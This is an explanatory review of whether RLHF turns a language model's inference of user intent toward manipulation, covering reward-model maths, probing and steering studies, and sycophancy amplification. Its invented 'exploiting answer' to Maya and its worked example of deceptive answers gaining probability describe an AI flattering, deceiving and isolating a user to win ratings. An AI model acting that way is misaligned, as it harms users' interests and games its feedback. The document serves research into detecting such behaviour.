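# Does RLHF turn a language model's representation of human intent toward manipulation?

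## What is the concern, and what is needed to follow it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then pushes the model toward answers that the second network scores highly. Before RLHF, the model has already learned from very large amounts of human writing to infer a good deal about what the person it is talking to knows, believes and wants. The concern is that rewarding the model for approval could lead it to use those inferences to win approval, by manipulation if necessary, rather than to help the person.

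In an invented example, Maya has spent months planning a shop that sells candles by subscription. In her plan, she assumes 400 subscribers by the third month, budgets nothing for advertising and puts all her savings into a two-year lease. She pastes the plan into a chat assistant, says she is really proud of it, and asks for an opinion. A model can infer from this message that Maya hopes for praise and that she wants the shop to survive.

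A useful answer first acknowledges her months of work, because someone in her mood will take criticism better that way. It then explains that nothing in the plan supports the figure of 400, and that without advertising it is hard to see where the subscribers would come from. It ends by suggesting that she collect fifty paid pre-orders before she signs the lease.

A flattering answer calls the plan inspiring and well thought out, and stops there.

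An exploiting answer praises the plan and doesn't mention that the advertising budget is missing. It tells Maya that founders with real vision always meet doubters, and suggests she keep the plan from her more cautious friends for now. It ends by asking her to rate the conversation if it gave her confidence. Maya is delighted and gives it the top rating.

All of these answers draw on the same inference, that Maya hopes for praise. Which one the model gives depends on how training has taught the model to use that inference. If people in Maya's position, or people who rate answers on behalf of users like her, prefer flattery to useful criticism, RLHF will make flattery more likely. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that, without constraints, a model trained this way likely has an incentive to obtain raters' approval by any means, including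 manipulation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a survey by Nguyen for the point that a model good at representing other minds could use that ability to adapt to people or to exploit them.

The concern combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about mechanism, and the first can be true without the second. A model that learned to praise every business plan would flatter Maya without using anything it had inferred about her. So evidence that RLHF makes models flatter people does not by itself show that RLHF has changed the model's *intent representation*, the pattern inside it that represents what the person is trying to achieve. A third kind of evidence falls between these two and concerns internal parts of the model that respond when a user states an opinion ("I think 400 subscribers is realistic"). Opinions differ from aims, but both belong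 to the *user model*, which is everything the language model has inferred about the person. Most of the existing evidence concerns behaviour or stated opinions.

### From a base model to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns from a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an open model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

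Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by training on prompts paired with good answers. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 33,000 prompts for comparisons to train InstructGPT, whose recipe others copied.

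From the comparisons developers train a reward model. This is a language model with a small extra output layer, so that it returns a single number r for a prompt x and an answer. The standard version assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts r until the answers that people chose get high probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the answers' scores. If the flattering answer to Maya scores one point above the useful one, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the flattering answer. If the gap is two points, the chance is 88%. The formula has no term for whether an answer was true or what later happened to the shop. These affect the score only to the extent that raters noticed them and based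 their choices on them.

In the reinforcement learning step the assistant model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the copy it started from (usually the model after SFT), and y is an answer sampled from π. E is the average over prompts and answers. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when π gives high probability to answers that π₀ would hardly ever produce. Developers choose β, and the smaller it is, the further π can move from π₀ to increase its reward. In theory, the best solution is π₀ with its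 answers reweighted by their scores. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert explains that optimising a proxy hard enough raises the scores but makes the answers worse.

RLHF updates the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it could, in principle, alter whatever the model uses to work out what Maya wants. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a misconception the idea that RLHF changes only the model's manners.

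It also matters who rates the answers. In the standard setup, the rater is a paid annotator with no shop or savings at stake. The exploiting answer above works on Maya, but an annotator might well find it creepy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers are increasingly interested in feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The person the model can influence then also supplies its reward. They argue more generally that any system trained to maximise a signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal, which includes annotators.

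RLHF in this sense excludes two related methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but trains no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, so that the probability of the chosen answer rises, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. If raters favoured flattery, a model trained with DPO learns to favour it too. But DPO usually uses a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new ones and can find a tactic that was not in the data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program that checks, for example, whether the sum of the primes below 20 came out as 77 or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and returns 1 or 0. A model may find improper ways to pass such a check, but there is no rater for it to manipulate.

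Finished assistants have usually gone through several of these stages. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 RLVR prompts. Lambert describes newer recipes that train several specialist models and merge them. A difference between a base model and a finished assistant therefore comes from post-training as a whole, and attributing it to RLHF requires comparing the model at the stages in between.

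### Looking inside the model

While a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. The activations change with every text, while the weights are set in training and stay fixed as the model answers Maya. The *residual stream* is the running list of numbers at each token that passes up through the model's stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. If the middle layers compute that Maya hopes for praise, the residual stream has to carry that information for later layers to use it.

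*Attention heads* carry information from one token to another. For example, a head at the end of Maya's message can bring in information from the word "proud" many tokens earlier. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each token separately. A *circuit* is a set of attention heads and MLPs that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a small circuit, two heads might pick up signs of pride and a few MLPs might then raise the probability of congratulations.

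A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) built one for a situation very close to Maya's. Someone shares a thing they have made, and the probe uses the activations to classify whether they want it recognised or evaluated. Kwon tested the probe on phrasings that were not in its training data, since a probe can otherwise succeed by learning a few telltale words. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Kwon's paper is largely about this gap, and reports models that represent the wish for recognition but offer unrequested feedback anyway.

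Researchers intervene on a model's activations to find out whether a pattern affects behaviour. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations and watch the output. When Kwon added a direction tied to the wish for recognition, a model that had been giving tips mostly stopped. This shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. *Activation patching* comes closer to the model's ordinary workings. A researcher runs the model once on Maya's proud message and once on a version in which she asks for blunt criticism. The researcher then replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, in the proud run with the same component's output from the blunt run. If the answer becomes more critical, that component carries part of the difference between the two messages, and the model uses that information.

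### Four things that "rewiring" can mean

People who worry that RLHF rewires a model can mean quite different changes, so it helps to have separate words for them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists earlier studies that describe fine-tuning differently: in one, it strengthened an existing circuit; in another, it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities; and in a third, DPO bypassed an ability without removing it.

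*Retuning* keeps a circuit's function but makes it act more strongly, more weakly or in new contexts. The base model was trained on many exchanges in which somebody shares good news and others congratulate them, so it may well have a circuit that leads from signs of pride to praise. After retuning, the same circuit produces more praise for Maya, or activates on a hint of pride in a question about tax.

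In *rerouting*, an existing representation remains but drives different outputs. The model still represents that Maya hopes for praise, and a probe fitted to the base model can still detect this. But the representation now leads the model to drop the criticism instead of softening its wording, as it did before. In its plainest form, the concern is about this change: the model understands Maya as well as ever, but that understanding now makes its responses worse for her.

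*Re-encoding* changes the representation itself, so the old probe no longer reads it properly. Suppose the base model represented "wants praise" and "wants the shop to survive" as clearly separate. Training might blend them into something closer to "will be pleased by this", and a probe for Maya's real aim would then return nonsense or, worse, a plausible but wrong reading. This can happen even when the activations look stable overall. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that SFT barely changed the overall geometry of the activations but substantially changed the features that a fixed decoding tool extracted from them. That study concerned SFT, so it illustrates the possibility but provides little evidence about RLHF.

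*New construction* means that training builds a circuit the base model did not have. Here, that circuit might estimate how Maya would rate each possible answer and work out which weakness to leave out. This is the most alarming version, and probably the easiest to claim by mistake. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits made of attention heads tend to move during post-training, while those in the MLPs mostly stay in place. A search that tracks only which heads matter could therefore mistake an old computation that has moved for a new one.

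Several of these changes can happen in one training run, and they call for different remedies. A developer might reduce a retuned circuit's activity, but a monitor that relies on an old probe could miss re-encoding completely.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems along four axes. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. On one account they discuss, the influence does *harm* if the person would have been better off without it.

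The exploiting answer to Maya does badly on three of the axes: a high rating brings reward, Maya does not know that the answer left out the advertising budget for the sake of her rating, and she may lose her savings. Whether there was intent is harder to determine, and the last part of this section discusses it.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with each axis and do not offer the axes as a checklist. An incentive to manipulate is weak evidence by itself, because training may never lead the system to act on it. Harm depends on values. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form steers people without much thought on their part, but many would call the result good. The paper leans toward requiring covertness, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise bases its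 definition on covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises a good counterexample, the guilt trip, which works even though its target can often see it. The most workable definition therefore treats covertness as typical but not required: manipulation is influence by means that bypass or exploit a person's judgement, typically covertly and against their interests.

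*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a person at the cost of truth or of their interests. The flattering answer to Maya is sycophantic. It becomes manipulative when the praise serves to get something from her by appealing to her hopes. A general habit of praise need not do that, so sycophancy scores can rise without any manipulation.

*Deception* means causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, since a person can also manipulate by saying only true things. Their example is someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. An answer to Maya that accurately listed five candle shops that succeeded, and none that failed, would work the same way.

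*Honest persuasion* is open about its goal and gives reasons that the other person can check. The useful answer tries to change Maya's mind about the lease, so influence itself is not the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the border between persuasion and manipulation is disputed in practice. For example, the useful answer opens with praise chosen for its effect on Maya's mood. Most people would call that tact, presumably because it helps her take in the criticism.

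### Intent in a trained network

"Intent representation" always refers to the model's representation of Maya's intent. Whether the model has an intent of its own is a separate question, and Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't imply that it has a mind or moral status.

Intent can be defined by behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proposes, roughly, that a system intended an outcome if it adapts its behaviour when that outcome is already guaranteed. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) explains the test with a user who reports a heart attack. GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way and GPT-4 moves on to other advice, then by this test it intended the user to call.

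To apply the test to Maya, suppose her message mentions that she has already given the conversation top marks and cannot change them. By this definition, the rating was an intended outcome if the model now brings up the advertising budget, but not if it keeps flattering her. Even then, the flattery may exist only because it earned high ratings in training. An orchid that looks like a bee attracts bees without planning to, and a network could likewise please raters without computing anything about ratings when it answers. Such behaviour would be neither planned nor accidental, which makes it hard to classify under a definition that requires planning.

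Other definitions of intent are stricter or looser. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, count an action as intended if the agent had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by the agent's own world model and utility function. Nobody can yet identify either of those in a language model with confidence. For legal purposes, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent without examining the network, based on the designers, the product's purpose, the user or the foreseeable effects. The philosopher Baron argues that even a human can manipulate without knowing it, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they reach it. That comes fairly close to describing a network trained hard on approval without any penalty for how it gets that approval.

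Interpretability researchers can test something narrower than any of these by using patching to check whether the model's representation of what Maya hopes for affects whether it leaves out the advertising budget. A positive result would show that the model was using that representation against her, whether or not that counts as intent.

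## Do language models represent a person's intent before RLHF?

RLHF can redirect a model's representation of what Maya wants only if the model has one before RLHF starts. There is some reason to expect that it does, because a network that predicts human writing should do better if it represents what the writer wants. Someone who has just said she is proud of her plan will continue differently from someone who has asked for its flaws. In 2022 Jacob Andreas conjectured that text predictors would come to represent the writer for roughly this reason. But a network could also predict much of the text from familiar phrases, without representing the writer's aim. Kwon's 2026 paper has the most direct evidence, though most of its experiments used finished assistants.

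### Reading a sender's aim from the activations

Kwon wrote 120 short messages, two for each of 60 things the sender has made and is sharing. The two messages begin differently but end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender doesn't usually share what they make but is proud of this one, and so wants recognition. In the other, the sender asks for bluntness because they would rather hear about the flaws before they publish.

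The first model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open assistant from Alibaba. The probe used the activations at the last position before the reply begins. The words immediately before that position are the same in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the opening clause.

To guard against telltale words, Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. Under the same procedure, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses a message's words but not their order, got 48% right, about as good as guessing. The probe got 74% right at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. When Kwon trained and tested the probe on the same phrasings, it scored 100% even at layer 6. So with unfamiliar wording, the two intents separate cleanly only after many layers of processing, as one would expect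 if the model computes something from the clause.

Only the evaluation messages contained an instruction ("be blunt"), which the probe could also have used to tell the two kinds of message apart. In a further test, both kinds of sender gave instructions, and those who wanted recognition asked the model to just celebrate with them. At its best layer, the probe still scored between 96% and 100% on four models, compared with 69% for the bag of words.

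Kwon ran the main test on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe scored 99% on both. Both models therefore contained the information about intent before they were trained as assistants. Scores were about the same on the finished versions, but post-training may still have changed the representation. Kwon appears to have fitted a new probe to each version, and a new probe would score equally well if post-training had re-encoded intent in a different direction.

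### When the sender doesn't say what they want

Maya never asks for praise or says that she wants her shop to survive, so the test closest to her case is one where the model has to infer the aim. In that test, Kwon replaced the opening clause with context. Some messages said that the work was a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests that they want it appreciated. Others said that it was going into the sender's portfolio, which suggests that they want it checked. The probe scored 87% to 95% across six assistant models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 93% on a model with 32 billion.

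The bag of words scored 65% this time, so the wording partly reveals the intent. A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, and the probe might be detecting that warmth instead of intent. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it got 83% right on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would give 50%. This is rather weak evidence that the models represent intent independently of tone. On a different contrast, between people who want someone to listen to a difficulty and people who want it solved, the probe scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for the bag of words.

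Kwon reports results for base models only on messages where the sender says what they want, so the claim that pretraining alone teaches a model to infer unstated intents is an extrapolation from post-trained assistants. The extrapolation is probably sound. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained only on stated intents correctly classified all 23 messages that Kwon had written freely, including one from a person who was six months sober and wanted to tell someone. If stated and unstated intents share a direction in the assistant, they may well share one in the base model too, though post-training could have taught the model to connect them.

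Research on other tasks is consistent with the idea that the ability comes from pretraining, though none of it examines how a person's intent is represented inside a base model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained to imitate human users predicted real users' text better when they started from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026), base and instruction-tuned models both learned to infer the intent behind a question before answering it. The instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and learned faster, but the gap was small after both had received the same training.

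*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether models could name a human's hidden goals in planning problems where a robot had been told only some of them. The Qwen model named 75% of the hidden goals in one domain, while the Gemma model named 30% in another. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the information. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) collected harmless-looking answers from an assistant that had secret instructions to want to harm the user. It then compared the probability a base model assigned to these answers after a description of such an assistant and after a neutral description. Over batches of 30 answers, this comparison separated the secretly hostile assistant from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The post-trained model scored 0.36 when asked outright which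 assistant had written the answers. These answers came from an AI, not a person, so the result is only loosely comparable to Maya's case.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified perfectly who wanted recognition, yet the model gave these people what they wanted only 65% of the time. Its other replies offered unrequested feedback. Kwon scored the replies with a list of feedback phrases, and on a sample of 60, the scores matched the majority of three human raters in 88% of cases. Some failures were mild, such as a reply that called the project exciting and offered to help with any feedback. Two of the other five models had a similar gap, with Qwen2.5-7B giving people what they wanted 60% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 57%. The remaining three already did so in 82% to 93% of cases.

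Kwon then steered Qwen2.5-3B by adding the probe's learned direction to the model's activations at layer 30. The share of replies that honoured the wish for recognition rose from 65% to 98%. A plain instruction in the prompt raised it to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to help.

Kwon found layer 30 by sweeping through later layers after steering at layer 24 left the figure at 67%, even though the probe was already perfect there. Because a search like this can find a setting that works by chance, Kwon chose the layer and strength on half of the objects and measured the effect on the other half. In the two models checked this way, the figure still rose, from 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon did not run this check on the other four models.

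When Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B toward evaluation, 17 of 24 replies contained feedback, compared with 3 when Kwon steered it toward recognition. This difference of 14 was only slightly larger than the largest effect among 48 random directions of the same size, which was 13.

The experiment's definition of success is also odd from Maya's point of view. A reply honours her wish for recognition if it acknowledges the plan without criticising it, so the flattering answer would pass and the useful one would fail. The steering also suppressed criticism that people had explicitly requested. In one Qwen model, the share of replies giving the requested feedback fell from 77% to 7%. Kwon acknowledges that the same technique could make a model sycophantically withhold useful criticism. Some small assistants therefore contain a direction, closely tied to a person's wish for recognition, that can suppress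 criticism. They use it only partially by default, and using it more strongly would not obviously be an improvement.

The gap between representing intent and acting on it is weak evidence of what RLHF did, since Kwon measured replies only from finished assistants. Kwon also worked alone as an independent researcher, most of the messages come from templates, and the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier.

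### Rewriting what a model believes about its user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model's whole model of the user rather than a single wish. The researchers first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. One attribute, close to Maya's case, was whether the user wanted truth, confirmation or help persuading others. The researchers asked each question with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer. They took these averages as the model's beliefs about the user, which may be wrong.

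The next step uses two frozen copies of the same model. A *teacher* reads the conversation. A *student* gets only a question about the user and never sees the conversation. Two small matrices, A and B, connect them:

v = A·h(teacher), h′(student) = h(student) + B·v.

Here h stands for the activations at one chosen layer. A compresses the teacher's 4,096 numbers into a *user vector* v of 128 numbers, and B adds that vector to the student's activations. Training changes only A and B, and continues until the student's answers match the beliefs collected at the start. The student gets all its information about this user through v.

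An ordinary probe can then read the vector. To change it, Holmov and colleagues averaged v separately over conversations in which the model took the user to be, for example, male or female. They added the difference between the averages to the model's activations through B and asked the model about the user again. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that changed. For comparison, they also steered with a direction computed from the raw activations and with a random direction of the same size.

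| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector changes answers more often than a random vector in every model, but the margin is very wide only in Llama. In Qwen3, a random vector changes more than a quarter of the answers. Editing a model's representation of one user attribute also disturbs many others. In Llama, the targeted attribute flipped 78% of the time, while the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average.

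The experiment on refusal comes closest to showing that a belief about a person's intent drives behaviour. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a standard set of harmful requests, and it refused 98% of them. They then shifted its belief about the user from adversarial toward benign without changing the requests, and refusals fell to 62%. Shifts of the same size in random directions reduced refusals to 87%, as did shifting the model's belief about the user's gender. About 11 points of the 36-point fall therefore come from disturbing the network, and the other 25 depend on the direction of the shift.

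It is less certain that this direction represents intent. It nearly coincides with the directions from sceptical to trusting, from intolerant to tolerant of AI errors, and from hostile to conversational, so it looks more like a broad impression of the user's friendliness than a representation of their goals. More than half of the training conversations also came from a collection of adversarial prompts, so the contrast between adversarial and benign users is presumably also a contrast between dangerous and ordinary requests. Adding the difference might therefore lead the model to represent the request itself as safer, and a control based on gender wouldn't reveal that.

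All three models were instruction-tuned, so the experiments cannot show when their user models arose. The models represent users in similar ways. After a simple rotation, a user vector from one model transferred its belief to another model 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This similarity might come from pretraining or from similar post-training.

### How much does the wording give away?

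*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early demonstration of reading a user model from a chatbot's activations. Its probes read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94% to 98% accuracy. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. They also built a prototype that showed people what the chatbot had inferred about them and let them change it.

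*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well a classifier could predict the users' attributes in those conversations from the text alone, without the model's activations. Using counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, the classifier predicted age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and socioeconomic status with 96%. None of the published reading probes did clearly better. Accuracy was much the same when the classifier used only the pretend users' turns, so the cues were in what those users wrote. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of what the classifier had learned was GPT-3.5's style rather than the users' attributes.

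To put such scores on a common scale, Garg measures a probe by how much of the available room above a simple baseline it fills:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the accuracy of predicting from the wording alone, and the ceiling is the accuracy someone could reach from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for the dashboard. The floors are 92% to 98%, which leaves almost no room for a probe to show anything beyond what the wording predicts. Because the conversations were written to make the attribute visible, Garg concludes that the high accuracies can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model.

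The same comparison is possible for the intent probes:

| What the probe predicts | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender (Chen and colleagues) | 92% | 94% |
| User's education (Chen and colleagues) | 97% | 96% |
| Recognition or evaluation, stated (Kwon) | 48% | 100%; base models 99% |
| Recognition or evaluation, inferred (Kwon) | 65% | 87–95% |
| Support or help, inferred (Kwon) | 57% | 71–86% |

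With a ceiling of 1, the stated-intent probes close almost all of the gap between the score from wording alone and the ceiling. The formula gives roughly 0.63 to 0.86 for inferred intent and 0.33 to 0.67 for support or help. So the results for stated intent, including those for the base models, easily hold up against this criticism, and those for inferred intent partly hold up.

The comparison makes Kwon's probes look somewhat better than they are. A classifier that only counts words is at a disadvantage on unseen phrasings, because the words it learned may not appear in them. A classifier that recognized phrases with similar meanings would do better, even without representing the sender, but Kwon reports no such baseline for the messages. The decoding therefore shows only that the model represents the gist of the opening clause and still has it available when the reply begins. That is less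 than a model of a person with aims, though any such model would presumably start there.

Holmov and colleagues report no wording baseline for their probes, so the same objection applies to the decoding half of their paper. Their results also suggest that probes trained on templates may fail on natural text. Probes trained on plain declarations such as "I don't have much money" were almost perfect on new messages of that type, but scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing gives about 0.34. Kwon's probe did transfer from templates to freer text, but only to those 23 messages by the same author. Wording can't explain the flip rates or the fall in refusals, because the text stayed the same while the activations changed.

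### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a probe predicts intent clearly better than the prompt's wording does, the model may not use the information the probe detects, as Garg also notes. In the refusal study, Holmov and colleagues used a prompt's position along the intent direction to predict with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse it. This accuracy alone proves little, because a request for a bomb recipe will look adversarial and be refused even if neither causes the other. The researchers had evidence of a causal link only when they moved the activations along that direction and refusals fell.

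Steering can't show whether a model ordinarily relies on a representation, which would require patching or removing it. Kwon ran a related test, switching off the later attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B one at a time to see whether a single head was keeping the model from honouring the wish for recognition. At best, this made the model honour the wish in one more message out of sixteen, so the route from the represented wish to the reply remains unknown. The two base models were studied only by decoding, which shows that they contain the information that a sender wants recognition, but not whether it affects what they write.

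## When does rewarding approval favour manipulation over help?

The reward determines which answers training makes more likely, whatever happens inside the network. For a fixed reward, the RLHF objective can be solved exactly, so we can calculate how much a given amount of extra reward for flattery or deception would shift the answers Maya gets.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt, Maya's message, and let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y. These probabilities together are called the model's *policy*. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting policy π₀. Now define another policy,

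π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z. With this expression in place of r, the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · D_KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

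Suppose the starting model gives Maya an honest answer with probability 0.70, a flattering one with probability 0.25 and a deceptive one with probability 0.05. The deceptive answer falsely tells her that candle subscriptions usually pass 400 customers by the third month. Suppose also that the rewards are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then prefer flattery to honesty 62% of the time and deception to honesty 73% of the time.

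| | Honest | Flattering | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. A developer who only lowers β turns an occasional lie into the most common answer.

A short calculation gives the rate of change for any kind of behaviour. Let g be a measure of an answer, for example 1 if it is deceptive and 0 otherwise, and let t = 1/β, which grows as the penalty shrinks. Differentiating π* shows that each answer's probability changes at the rate π*(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] ). Answers that score above the current average gain probability, and the others lose it. Summing over answers gives

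dE[g]/dt = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r] = Cov(g, r),

where all averages are over the answers of the current policy π*. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the property tend to earn more reward.

In the example, the average reward before training is 1.175. The covariances are −0.12 for honesty, +0.08 for flattery and +0.04 for deception, so flattery initially grows twice as fast as deception. Flattery peaks at about 40%, when β is near 0.38 and the average reward reaches 1.5. After that, flattery scores below average and declines as deception replaces it. Someone who measured only flattery would see the problem level off and then improve, even though deception kept increasing.

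### When agreement earns more than correction

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this reasoning to prompts in which the user conveys a false belief. It defines a policy's sycophancy as the probability that the policy endorses that belief. The analysis assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and that training reaches π* exactly.

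Let p be the probability that the base policy agrees with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Then the probability of agreement changes by exactly

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Agreement therefore increases if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, so in practice training changes agreement little when the model has high confidence in its answer. In Maya's case, the flattering and deceptive answers both endorse her figure of 400, and agreement rises from 30% to 60% at β = 0.5.

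With weak optimisation (large β), the condition simplifies, and training increases agreement if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong answer, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.5. At β = 5 training increases agreement, but at β = 2 it reduces it, because the few high-scoring corrections get much more weight. Similarly, a few very highly rewarded sycophantic answers can lead training to increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average.

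Shapira and colleagues then relate the reward to the raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds, log( q / (1 − q) ), where q is the probability that a rater picks a given agreeing answer over a given correcting one. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. When the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, the reward is guaranteed to favour the same side as the average log-odds only if the raters' bias is large relative to the error in the fit.

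Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the majority.

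They also tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This optimises for reward without changing any weights. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This is good support for the theory's prediction about the direction in which sycophancy changes.

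The figure of 30% to 40% is less secure. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two sets of answers, so, as they acknowledge, the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging or assertive style. Some prompts contain no error to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

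### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics yields a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does, Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest to π*. They prove that it results from ordinary RLHF with a modified reward,

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), with λ = max( 0, β · log(m₁ / m₀) ),

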